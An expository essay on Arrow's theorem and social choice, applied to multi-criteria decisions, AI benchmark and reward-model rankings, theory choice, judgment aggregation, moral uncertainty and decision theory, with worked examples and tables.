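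Comparing only pairs avoids this reversal, but clones can still change the scores. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) had a language model write descriptions of Paris and judge them in place of people with different tastes. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score at first, but descriptions about art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies to the data. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, and it kept the scores roughly stable. The remedy depends on how developers measure similarity, and the experiment does not show how often copies matter in practice.

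Real reward models calculate an answer's score from its features, so some combinations of scores are impossible. This can make them violate even weak Pareto, which the Borda count satisfies. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give an example in which three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A score proportional to that feature can never put the middle answer first, even if everyone prefers it. The paper also introduces a way of fitting scores that penalizes conflicts with unanimous and majority preferences. On one set of real human judgments, it produced 16 percent fewer such conflicts than the usual method.

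## Ranking options by several criteria

Someone choosing a flat may care about the rent, the size and the journey to work. Each criterion gives a ranking of the available flats, and these rankings form a profile, with criteria in place of people. Arrow's theorem then applies to any rule for combining the rankings, provided that his conditions also apply.

### Criteria in place of voters

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May treated criteria as voters in 1954. Experimenters had found that people who compared options one pair at a time often preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. May suggested that they were choosing whichever option was better on more criteria. Suppose rent ranks three flats A, B, C, size ranks them B, C, A, and the journey ranks them C, A, B. A person who chooses this way will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is Condorcet's cycle. In 1986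 Arrow and Hervé Raynaud published a book that applied the framework to industrial decisions.

Weak Pareto transfers easily to ranking by several criteria. If one flat is cheaper, larger and closer to work than another, it is better overall, provided the list of criteria is complete. The flat-hunter also has Arrow's reason for wanting a full ranking, since the best flat may already be taken.

Non-dictatorship is harder to defend because a criterion, unlike a person, has no claim to influence the decision. An airline could reasonably let safety override comfort whenever they conflict. Unrestricted domain is doubtful when the criteria depend on each other. If larger flats always cost more, for example, size and rent can only produce opposite rankings.

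Under Arrow's independence condition, the overall ranking of two flats may depend only on which flat is better on each criterion. It cannot matter whether one is £5 or £500 a month cheaper. Arrow saw no way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. But rent and travel time are measurable, and someone who knows how much extra rent she would pay to save ten minutes can weigh a difference in one against a difference in the other. The condition is therefore harder to defend for criteria than for voters.

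The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a different objection in the 1980s, when she considered moral values as criteria. A voter may come to prefer y to x, but a criterion's ranking of given options is fixed. A fixed list of flats with known rents, sizes and journeys has only one profile, so a condition that compares profiles rules nothing out.

This objection is weaker if someone must choose a method before measuring the options or plans to use it repeatedly. A letting agency that ranks new flats every week will meet many patterns of rankings, but they will concern different flats. To link its verdicts, the agency would need something like strong neutrality, which applies across different pairs of options.

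### A copy that reverses a ranking

Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process uses more information than rankings. The decision-maker compares the options two at a time on each criterion and judges how many times better one is than the other. The method turns these ratios into scores and normalises them by dividing each score by the total for that criterion, so that the scores add up to 1. An option's overall score is the sum of its normalised scores, each weighted by the importance of its criterion.

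Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, used an example with three equally important criteria to show that adding a copy of the best option can make the original lose.

| Criterion | Ratio of A, B and C | Normalised scores of A and B | After adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 : 9 : 1 | 0.09 and 0.82 | 0.05 and 0.45 |
| Second | 9 : 1 : 1 | 0.82 and 0.09 | 0.75 and 0.08 |
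| Third | 8 : 9 : 1 | 0.44 and 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.33 |
| Overall | | 0.45 and 0.47 | 0.37 and 0.29 |

B wins at first, but A wins once the copy is available, because of the normalisation. On the first criterion, the copy raises the total from 11 to 20, so each point is worth little more than half as much as before. On the second, where B scores badly, the total rises only from 11 to 12. B's eight-point lead on the first criterion used to cancel A's eight-point lead on the second, but now B's lead is worth 0.40 and A's is worth 0.67.

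This can happen even when the list of options stays the same. With four options throughout, B ranks above A when the fourth has the same scores as C, and below A when the fourth has the same scores as B. A's and B's own scores do not change between the two cases, so the method violates even the version of independence that median grading satisfies.

### Should a copy ever matter?

Saaty replied that rankings sometimes ought to reverse, and *Rank, Normalization and Idealization in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 2003) applies the same ratios to a factory. Three divisions of equal capacity make products A, B and C, and B has the largest output, with 46,970 tons to A's 45,117. The factory then adds a product that takes the same share of each division as B. A's output falls to 36,547 tons and B's to 28,888, so A becomes the largest product. Normalisation describes a physical limit in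 this case because the new product takes capacity from the others, whereas adding a flat to a list takes nothing from the flats already there.

Another of Saaty's examples concerns a woman choosing a hat. She prefers hat A to hat B until she learns that the shop has a second A, and then buys B so as not to meet someone in the same hat. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty gives style a weight of 0.4 and rareness a weight of 0.6. At first the hats are equally rare. Once the shop has the copy, he scores B as six times as rare as A, and B wins by 0.51 to 0.24. But the reversal comes from the new rareness scores, because B still wins, by 0.61 to 0.39, if we keep those scores and leave the copy out of the calculation.

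Saaty accepts that copies would not matter to someone buying a computer, and thinks the decision-maker should decide whether they count. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, answers that anyone who cares about scarcity should make it a criterion. He considers a reversal justified if a new option changes the decision-maker's comparisons or suggests a new criterion. For example, seeing a BMW might remind someone buying a family car that handling matters, and this could change how they rank the other cars even if the BMW is withdrawn.

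Schoner also thinks that a justified reversal should normally remain after the new option is withdrawn. This is too strict for the hats, since removing the second A would make the first one rare again. His other test works better for the hats, because the second A changes how A and B compare on rareness. In Belton and Gear's example, the new option doesn't change how A and B compare on any criterion.

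Problems also arise with options that are not literal copies. Suppose someone rates summer activities for enjoyment and exercise, and tennis ranks above golf. If hiking has the same ratings as tennis, adding it can put golf first, even though the person prefers both tennis and hiking to golf.

### Keeping the units fixed

Schoner explains the problem by treating the weights as exchange rates, which convert scores on different criteria into a common unit. Normalising the scores again changes the units, so the old rates no longer apply. He gives the example of two houses. In the first, location is worth 20 and size is worth 5, so location is worth four times as much as size. In the second, location is worth 4 and size is worth 10, so size is worth two and a half times as much as location. Asking which criterion is more important therefore makes no sense without saying how much of each is at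 stake.

Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, describe three repairs:

- Keep the original units when a new option arrives, and let the scores add up to more than 1.
- Normalise again, but increase each criterion's weight in proportion to the growth in its total.
- Give a chosen option a score of 1 on each criterion, set the weights by comparing the values of those scores, and keep both fixed.

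In Belton and Gear's example, the totals grow from 11 to 20, from 11 to 12 and from 18 to 27, so the second repair changes the weights from a third each to about 41, 25 and 34 percent. B then beats A by 0.32 to 0.31, the same ratio as before the copy was added. *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines Belton and Gear's own repair, which also adjusts the ratios between the weights.

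Saaty's alternative divides each score by the highest score on that criterion instead of by the total. Adding a copy of B doesn't change the highest scores, so B stays ahead. But a new option can still reverse the ranking if it sets a new highest score on some criterion, much as a new best payoff can under minimax regret.

In Saaty's example, A is three times as good as B on efficiency and half as good on cost, and leads by 0.75 to 0.67. Adding a third option that is twice as efficient as A, but very poor on cost, reduces A's score to 0.50 and B's to 0.58, so B now leads. To prevent this reversal, Saaty keeps the original highest scores as the standard and lets the third option score above 1.

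Multiplying the scores avoids the problem without any fixed standard. Normalisation divides every option's score on a criterion by the same number, so it cannot change the order of the products. In Belton and Gear's example, A's product is 1 × 9 × 8 = 72 and B's is 9 × 1 × 9 = 81, so B wins with or without the copy. Saaty objects that multiplying distorts results when the criteria share a unit such as dollars. That is a good reason to add the scores in such cases, but criteria often have no common unit.

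### Two skaters change places

At the 1995 world figure skating championships, the women performed a short programme and a longer free skate. Their totals combined places instead of scores. Each skater's total was half her place in the short programme plus her place in the free skate, and the lowest total won. The table uses the places listed by Surf Wiki.

| Skater | Short programme | Free skate | Total | Total without Kwan |
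|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Lu | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Surya Bonaly | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Nicole Bobek | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Michelle Kwan | 5 | 3 | 5.5 | – |

According to Flying Colours Maths' *Ice, Ice, Maybe*, Bobek was second and Bonaly third before Kwan's free skate. Kwan placed third in the free skate, which moved Bobek down to fourth in that segment and put Bonaly ahead of Bobek overall. Kwan finished fourth overall.

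This also violates Arrow's own condition. If Kwan had skated slightly worse than Bobek, Bobek would have finished second, even though the list of skaters and the order of Bobek and Bonaly in each part would have been the same.

In 2004 the International Skating Union replaced the system of places with one based on points. Judges now mark the individual jumps, spins and other elements along with the overall quality of the performance, and a skater's final score is the sum of her points from both parts. One skater's performance can no longer change the order of two others who have already received their scores.

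### Benchmarks with many tasks

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks, such as HELM, rank each model by its average win rate, which is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins across all tasks. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count.

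In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models compete on nine tasks, and two of them tie with ten pairwise wins each. A fourth model then joins, which leaves the order of the original three unchanged on every task. The first of the tied models beats the fourth on six tasks and the second beats it on all nine, so the second now leads by 19 wins to 16.

Their version of Arrow's theorem also avoids Hurley's objection. Because a task cannot rank the same models differently, they vary the list of models. Their independence condition applies to different models that occupy the same positions on two lists. For example, if every task ranks the first two models on one list the same way as the first two on another, the benchmark must also rank both pairs the same way. This condition is close to strong neutrality.

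To measure instability, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven benchmarks that use win rates. They then searched for the selection of remaining models that would most disturb the order of the top group. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. But seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half that ranking was two places. The figures also describe the most disruptive selection the search found, not the effect of adding an ordinary model.

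Adding a model to a benchmark that averages numerical scores cannot change how the other models rank against each other, because it does not affect their averages. For seven such benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models' scores on the task but keeps their order, so in effect it reduces the task's weight. The change could reverse the order of 54 percent of all pairs of models on OpenLLM, where tasks often rank models differently, and 12 percent on SuperGLUE, where tasks mostly rank them similarly. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between differences in the tasks' rankings and instability was 0.96. But the test was severe, since it could randomise 99 percent or more of a task's answers.

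Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat measures such as accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters. On HELM's version of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, they found 44 subjects in which adding a model reversed the order of two others. In world history, for instance, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was the least accurate model on the list, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed but not GPT-3.5.

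Pairwise majority would prevent such reversals, but Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 subjects when they searched through sets of three measures. In formal logic, for example, three of the models rank, from best to worst, GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 on accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 on speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 on brevity. These rankings follow the pattern of Condorcet's example, so two of the three measures put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two put Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two put GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

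They also looked for combinations of models and measures that rule out cycles. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations (41 percent), the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. A benchmark's designers can check for this before adopting pairwise majority, though rankings may no longer be single-peaked once a new model is added.

*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) combines rankings using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Luce's formula from single choices to whole rankings. The paper describes the model as robust to irrelevant alternatives, which is confusing because the model satisfies Luce's independence condition, not Arrow's condition of the same name.

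### Choosing between scientific theories

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for judging theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can reasonably give these different weights, so he concluded that there are many acceptable methods of choosing and no way to single out the right one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, used Arrow's theorem to argue that if Arrow's conditions apply to theory choice, there is no acceptable method of choosing among three or more theories.

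Okasha finds Arrow's conditions as plausible for choosing between theories as for voting. A theory that is simpler, more accurate and broader than its rival must be better. No single criterion should always prevail, and a method should work for any rankings the criteria produce. Whether one theory is better than another should not depend on how a third one ranks.

He considers several ways out and rejects them. Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options, and Kuhn's examples involve two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston, but scientists often have more. For example, if x and y are correlated, x may cause y, y may cause x, or something else may cause both. A strict empiricist might accept a dictatorship of fit with the data and use simplicity only to break ties. But real data contain errors, and a curve that passes through every point fits the errors too. Looking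 only for the best theory, without ranking the rest, leads to similar impossibility results.

Okasha prefers the solution Sen found for utilities, which is to use more information than rankings. Bayesian reasoning already does this by multiplying a theory's prior probability (its plausibility before the evidence) by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the theory is true). Suppose one theory has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.1, while its rival has 0.3 for both. The products are 0.06 and 0.09, so the rival ranks higher. If the rival's likelihood were 0.15, its product would be 0.045 and it would rank lower, although neither criterion's ranking of the two theories would change.

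Arrow's condition rules out that change, though the Bayesian method satisfies the weaker version for grades and scores. The Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between families of curves, works similarly. It takes the logarithm of the likelihood and subtracts the number of adjustable constants. A parabola has three constants and a straight line has two, so the parabola ranks higher only if its log-likelihood is more than 1 above the line's.

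Probabilities have a common scale, but a rule may be able to meet the other conditions even when the criteria have separate units. Okasha cites a result by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark that this is possible if each criterion has a natural zero and no option scores below it. Multiplying the scores is one such rule, and it is also the repair for the Analytic Hierarchy Process that doesn't require a fixed standard.

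The numbers are not always available. Okasha doubts that anyone can measure differences in fruitfulness, and he allows that large theories of the kind Kuhn discussed may permit only rankings. Jacob Stegenga, in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that the appeal to richer information is not compelling for theory choice. Where the appeal does succeed, it permits many rules, so Kuhn's original problem returns unless a further argument, such as those Bayesians offer, supports one of them.

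Grades are another possible source of information. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes them as a way to avoid the impossibility, and Boyer-Kassem (2026) returns to the idea in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. Scientists can grade theories without exact measurement, but they must judge whether "good" simplicity is worth as much as "good" accuracy.

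Michael Morreau replied to Okasha in 2015 with an argument similar to Hurley's. Kuhn's criteria can rank given theories in only a few ways, so a method does not have to handle every profile. Copernican astronomy, for instance, cannot become more or less simple than it is, although new data can change how well it fits.

Suppose, for example, that theory x is simpler than y and y is simpler than z, while fit may rank the three in any order without ties. A rule could then always put x first and rank y and z by fit. This rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence, always produces a ranking, and makes neither simplicity nor fit a dictator. If the overall ranking may not contain ties either, the only other rule that meets these conditions always puts z last and ranks x and y by fit. Morreau is right that Arrow's theorem does not apply here, but both rules are poor methods, because the first keeps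 the simplest theory first however badly it fits the data and the second keeps the most complex theory last however well it fits. To trade off simplicity and fit sensibly, scientists still need to know more than how the theories rank on each.

If fit is also fixed, there is only one profile and independence has no effect. But Morreau showed in 2014 that the impossibility theorems for single profiles might sometimes still apply to theory choice.

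### Combining kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence can also take the place of voters. Clinical trials, animal experiments and patient surveys may each produce a different ranking of rival hypotheses about a drug, based on how strongly they support each one. Stegenga argued in 2013 that Arrow's theorem limits how far scientists can combine such rankings.

Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 that unrestricted domain is the wrong assumption here. They appeal to confirmational holism, the view that evidence supports or counts against a hypothesis only in combination with other assumptions. Philosophers usually treat this as a difficulty, called the Duhem problem, because a failed prediction does not by itself show which assumption was false. Cresto and Tajer see holism as an advantage because it restricts the profiles that a method of combining evidence has to handle, which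 blocks Stegenga's argument.

Restricting which combinations of rankings can occur helps only if it excludes the ones that cause cycles, as Okasha points out about theory choice. If animal experiments and clinical trials are used to rank hypotheses about a drug, and both rely on the same assumption about how the body absorbs it, some combinations of rankings may be impossible. But pairwise majority could still produce a cycle if the remaining combinations included Condorcet's three rankings.

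## Combining judgments and moral theories

Courts, expert panels and cabinets have to decide whether statements are true, and some of those statements depend on others. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he had a valid contract (p) and broke it (q).

| Judge | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
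| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive paradox. In an example from *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005), a committee accepts that carbon dioxide emissions are above a threshold and that emissions above it will cause global warming, but rejects the conclusion that there will be global warming.

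### Impossibility theorems for judgments

The independence condition for judgments requires that the group's view of a proposition depend only on members' views of that proposition. If each judge gives the same answer about q in two cases, the court must also give the same answer about q in both, even if the judges' views on p differ. Systematicity also requires that the same pattern of answers produce the same verdict, whichever proposition the answers are about. It resembles strong neutrality for preferences.

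Christian List and Philip Pettit proved the first impossibility theorem for judgments in 2002. They required a rule to accept any profile of consistent and complete judgments and to return judgments that are also consistent and complete. They showed that no such rule can both satisfy systematicity and treat all members equally.

The example of the three judges shows why. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". Under equal treatment and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must give all three propositions the same verdict. It contradicts itself if it accepts all three, and also if it rejects all three, because it then holds that p and q are each false and that both are true.

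Systematicity matters here because this court could reach consistent judgments if only independence were required. It could accept each of p, q and "p and q" only if all three judges do, and reject it otherwise. The court would then reject all three propositions, which is consistent. This rule satisfies independence and has no dictator, although any judge can block a finding of liability. It violates systematicity because one vote is enough to reject p but not to accept it.

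Dietrich and List proved that independence does lead to a dictator when the propositions are more tightly connected. Roughly, a chain of implications must run from any proposition, or its negation, to any other, where each step may use further propositions on the list. The contract case has no such chain from "not q" to p. With these connections and one further technical condition, only a dictatorship satisfies independence and accepts whatever all members accept. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman independently proved this and a converse. If there are three or more members and a finite list of propositions, none of them trivially true or false, some rule without a dictator meets both requirements whenever the connections are missing.

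### Arrow's theorem as a special case

Suppose every proposition has the form "x is better than y". A person who ranks x above y and y above z accepts that x is better than y, that y is better than z and that x is better than z, and rejects the three reverse claims. Such judgments are consistent and complete exactly when they form a strict ranking. Condorcet's cycle is therefore another discursive paradox, in which majorities accept "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A".

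For these propositions, independence is Arrow's independence condition, and the requirement that the group accept whatever everyone accepts is weak Pareto. The propositions also have the required connections when there are at least three options. For example, "x is better than y" implies "x is better than z", given "y is better than z". Without ties, rejecting "x is better than y" means accepting "y is better than x", so chains of implication also run from rejecting one proposition to accepting another. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows.

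The chains extend a coalition's power from one proposition to others, as the first step of the coalition proof does. Suppose a coalition wins on one proposition against everyone else. If everybody accepts the helping propositions, the group must accept them too, so the coalition also wins on whatever follows from them and the first proposition. Independence extends that win to every profile with the same division of opinion on the conclusion. The court's unanimity rule fails here because, if people disagree about x and y, it rejects both "x is better than y" and "y is better than x".

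The match with Arrow is less exact when ties are possible. The propositions then have the form "x is at least as good as y", and independence makes the group's verdict on each one depend only on who accepts it. Like the faulty wording of Arrow's condition, this ignores whether those people strictly prefer x or are indifferent. Dietrich and List's theorem therefore gives a slightly weaker result than Arrow's in this case.

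Treating judgments as preferences is harder than the reverse. The propositions cannot serve as options because several of them can be true together. Whole sets of judgments could serve as options, but judges would then have to rank every possible set, which is much more than they report by voting on p and q.

### Should a court consider only the conclusion?

Independence is less appealing for judgments than for preferences. When voters compare two candidates, their opinions of a third are at best indirect evidence about the comparison. But the judges' views of p and q are their reasons for their views of "p and q", and independence prevents the court from using those reasons when it decides "p and q".

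A premise-based procedure uses those grounds. The court votes on p and on q, then draws the conclusion that follows. In the example, it accepts both premises and finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he is not liable.

This violates independence. Suppose judge 3 instead accepts p and rejects q. All three judges hold the same views about "p and q" as before, but a majority now rejects q, so the court finds the defendant not liable.

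A vote on the conclusion alone would clear him in both cases, but would leave the court without a collective account of its reasons. Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each judge has a 70 percent chance of being right about each premise, independently of the other judges and the other premise. If the defendant is liable, the premise-based procedure finds him liable 61 percent of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so only 49 percent of the time. But if only one premise is true, the premise-based procedure wrongly finds him liable 17 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a vote on the conclusion.

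The risk of strategic voting is a better argument for independence. Judge 2 accepts p but thinks the defendant is not liable. She can make the premise-based procedure find the defendant not liable by pretending to reject p. She could not do this under a majority vote on the conclusion. Someone who can choose which propositions count as premises may also be able to choose the result.

Dietrich and List leave open whether independence is a reasonable requirement. They see their theorems as valuable mainly for identifying which conditions a group would have to relax.

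### Moral theories as voters

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct also has to combine conflicting verdicts. According to Tarsney, the usual proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the act with the highest average score across the theories, weighted by the person's credence (degree of belief) in each. This method requires scores on a common scale, but some theories may only rank acts. Kant's ethics, for example, treats murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but arguably gives no meaning to the size of the differences.

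In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating such theories as voters, with votes in proportion to the person's credence in them, and using the Borda count. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea. Suppose someone has these credences:

| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | A, C, B |
| 0.55 | B, A, C |

If only A and B are available, B wins by 0.55 to 0.45. If C is available too, A gets 2 × 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.45 points, B gets 2 × 0.55 = 1.10, and C gets 0.45. Adding C therefore changes the recommendation from B to A, which violates contraction consistency.

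The Borda count also violates Arrow's own condition here, since B would beat A by 1.55 to 1.45 if the first theory ranked the acts in the order A, B, C. But Hurley's objection to comparing profiles applies too, because a theory's ranking of fully described acts is fixed. The available acts do change from one occasion to the next, so contraction consistency is the more pressing condition.

Someone could satisfy both conditions by always following the theory she has the most credence in. If her credences are fixed, this makes one theory a dictator, which is no more objectionable in itself than letting one criterion decide. MacAskill and colleagues object that following a single theory wastes information. They imagine a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him.

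| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

If she followed the most probable theory, she would convict, even though she has 65 percent credence that convicting is the worst option. The Borda count selects a retrial, which is certain to be at least second best. Pairwise majority also selects a retrial, so the case does not favour the Borda count over Condorcet's approach.

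### Changing one's mind about a theory

MacAskill and colleagues' main argument against Condorcet's approach relies on the requirement that becoming more confident in a theory never make the result worse according to that theory. In their example, a military commander has four ways of taking aid through enemy territory. She hears new arguments that raise her credence in the last theory in the table, while her credences in the others stay in the same proportions to one another.

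| Ranking, best to worst | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Minimax recommends D at first, because D's worst defeat, by 4/16, is the smallest. After one theory gains credence, C beats D by 8/20, while B's worst defeat is by 2/20, so minimax recommends B, even though that theory ranks D above B. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can fail in this way.

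The Borda count cannot, because extra credence in a theory adds more points to the acts that the theory ranks higher. In the example, its recommendation changes from A to D, which the last theory ranks higher. Other rules that give points by position share this property. MacAskill and colleagues single out the Borda count by also requiring all options to tie if, for every pair, the person thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one.

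They also point out that strategic voting is not a problem here. Moral theories are not agents that can misreport their rankings, and someone who misreports a theory's ranking deceives only herself. So one of the strongest reasons for requiring voting rules to satisfy independence does not apply to combining moral theories.

They are less sure how to answer the objection that the recommendation should not depend on the menu. One worry is that someone whose choices between pairs form a cycle might pay for a series of trades that leaves her worse off than when she began. In reply, they cite Arif Ahmed's 2017 argument that people with such preferences cannot be exploited this way. Calculating Borda scores over all conceivable acts would give the same ranking for every menu. But nobody could count how many conceivable acts are better or worse than a given one, so they tentatively calculate the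 scores from the available acts.

They take a similar approach to theories that measure differences between acts but share no common scale. Relative utilitarianism would make the distance between the worst and best acts' scores the same for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues instead equalize the variance of each theory's scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. They argue that this gives theories equal influence, but the variance also depends on which acts are available.

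### Two ways to flip a switch

The Borda count also depends on how we divide up the available acts. MacAskill and colleagues consider a runaway train that will kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flip a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it.

| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | switch, push, nothing |
| 30% | nothing, then switch and push tied |
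| 30% | nothing, switch, push |

To allow for ties, they score each act by the number of acts below it minus the number above it. Flipping the switch wins with 50 points, and doing nothing gets 40. If Sophie can flip the switch to the left or to the right, with the same effect, each way of flipping it still gets 50 points, but doing nothing gets 60 and wins.

This is the problem of clones again. MacAskill and colleagues solve it by giving each act a size and scoring each act by the total size of the acts ranked above and below it. If the three original acts each have size 1/3, the two ways of flipping the switch can each have size 1/6. Flipping the switch then scores about 16.7 and doing nothing 13.3, whether we count one way of flipping it or two.

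Christian Tarsney objected in 2019 that there may be no natural way to assign these sizes, so the recommendation could still depend on morally irrelevant facts. The sizes are easy to choose for two identical movements of a switch, but harder when the options are lying, telling the truth and the many ways of evading a question.

He also objected that the Borda count in effect turns rankings into measurements. In the first example, A gains an extra point over B under the first theory because C is ranked between them. When a voter ranks C there, it may be evidence that the voter prefers A to B more strongly. But if a moral theory really has no strengths of preference, C's position can't be evidence of them. MacAskill and colleagues can reply that they are looking for a reasonable compromise and do not claim to measure the theories' hidden strengths. They still need a reason to count a gap of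 two places twice as much as a gap of one.

Tarsney prefers a Condorcet method called the McKelvey uncovered set. When there are no pairwise ties, it excludes an option X if some option Y beats both X and everything X beats. In the first example, the theory with credence 0.55 determines every comparison, so B wins with or without C. The drawback is that any theory with more than half the credence always determines the outcome. The method also violates contraction consistency in Condorcet's cycle.

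### Future selves as voters

Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, uses voting to study choices by someone whose action gives her new evidence about the world. The voters are her possible future selves, one for each act she could perform. Each ranks all the acts using the beliefs she would have after performing her own. Briggs compares three theories:

- Evidential decision theory scores an act by the payoff the person would expect if she learned that she had performed it.
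- Causal decision theory uses her present beliefs about whatever her act cannot affect.
- Benchmark theory compares an act's payoff in each state with a benchmark for that state, then weights the differences by the beliefs she would have after performing the act.

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood proposes a theory that aims to stay close to causal decision theory while avoiding Andy Egan's counterexamples. Briggs calls it benchmark theory.

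Briggs argues that no decision rule can meet two plausible requirements, which are roughly as follows. The first, a Pareto condition, requires that if every future self prefers one act to another, the rule ranks that act higher. The second, self-sovereignty, requires the ranking of two acts to depend only on the selves who perform one of those two acts.

The conflict arises in a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who predicts and copies your move. If you played rock, you would expect the opponent to have played rock too, so you would wish you had played paper.

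| Self who played | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Rock | paper, rock, scissors |
| Paper | scissors, paper, rock |
| Scissors | rock, scissors, paper |

The selves who played rock and paper both prefer paper to rock. By self-sovereignty, the third self's opinion makes no difference, so the verdict must be the same as if she agreed with them. The Pareto condition then puts paper above rock. The same reasoning puts scissors above paper and rock above scissors, so the ranking is a cycle.

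Each theory violates some condition. Evidential decision theory can violate the Pareto condition, for example when a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. All of a person's future selves would prefer that she smoke, since smoking gives her pleasure and cannot change her genes. Yet the theory may rank not smoking higher, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene.

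Causal decision theory violates self-sovereignty. If a player is confident she will play scissors, she expects her opponent to play scissors too, so the theory ranks rock above paper. If she were confident she would play rock, it would rank paper above rock, even though the selves who play rock and paper have the same views in both cases.

Benchmark theory can violate the Pareto condition when there are three acts. In one example, the benchmark is the average payoff of the available acts, and a reliable predictor brings about state 1 if she expects the agent to choose A and state 2 otherwise.

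| Act | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| C | 11 | −1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |

The theory recommends B, although A has a higher payoff in both states and every future self prefers it to B. Without C, the benchmarks would both be 0.5, and A would win, scoring 0.5 to B's −0.5. The theory therefore also violates contraction consistency, much as minimax regret does.

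The two requirements produce a cycle without Arrow's independence condition, although some readers have described Briggs's result as an application of Arrow's theorem. Arrow's condition excludes voters' views of other options, whereas self-sovereignty excludes some voters altogether but doesn't restrict which of the remaining voters' views count. Adding comparable utilities offers a way out of Arrow's theorem but not out of this conflict, because the argument still works even if the rule can use everything the two relevant selves believe and want.

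Briggs thinks the conflict doesn't arise in most decisions, because the future selves usually agree. One reason comes from the "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory. A smoker who has already noticed her craving may learn nothing more about her genes by lighting a cigarette. In that case, her future selves have the same beliefs and rank the acts the same way, and all three theories recommend the same act.
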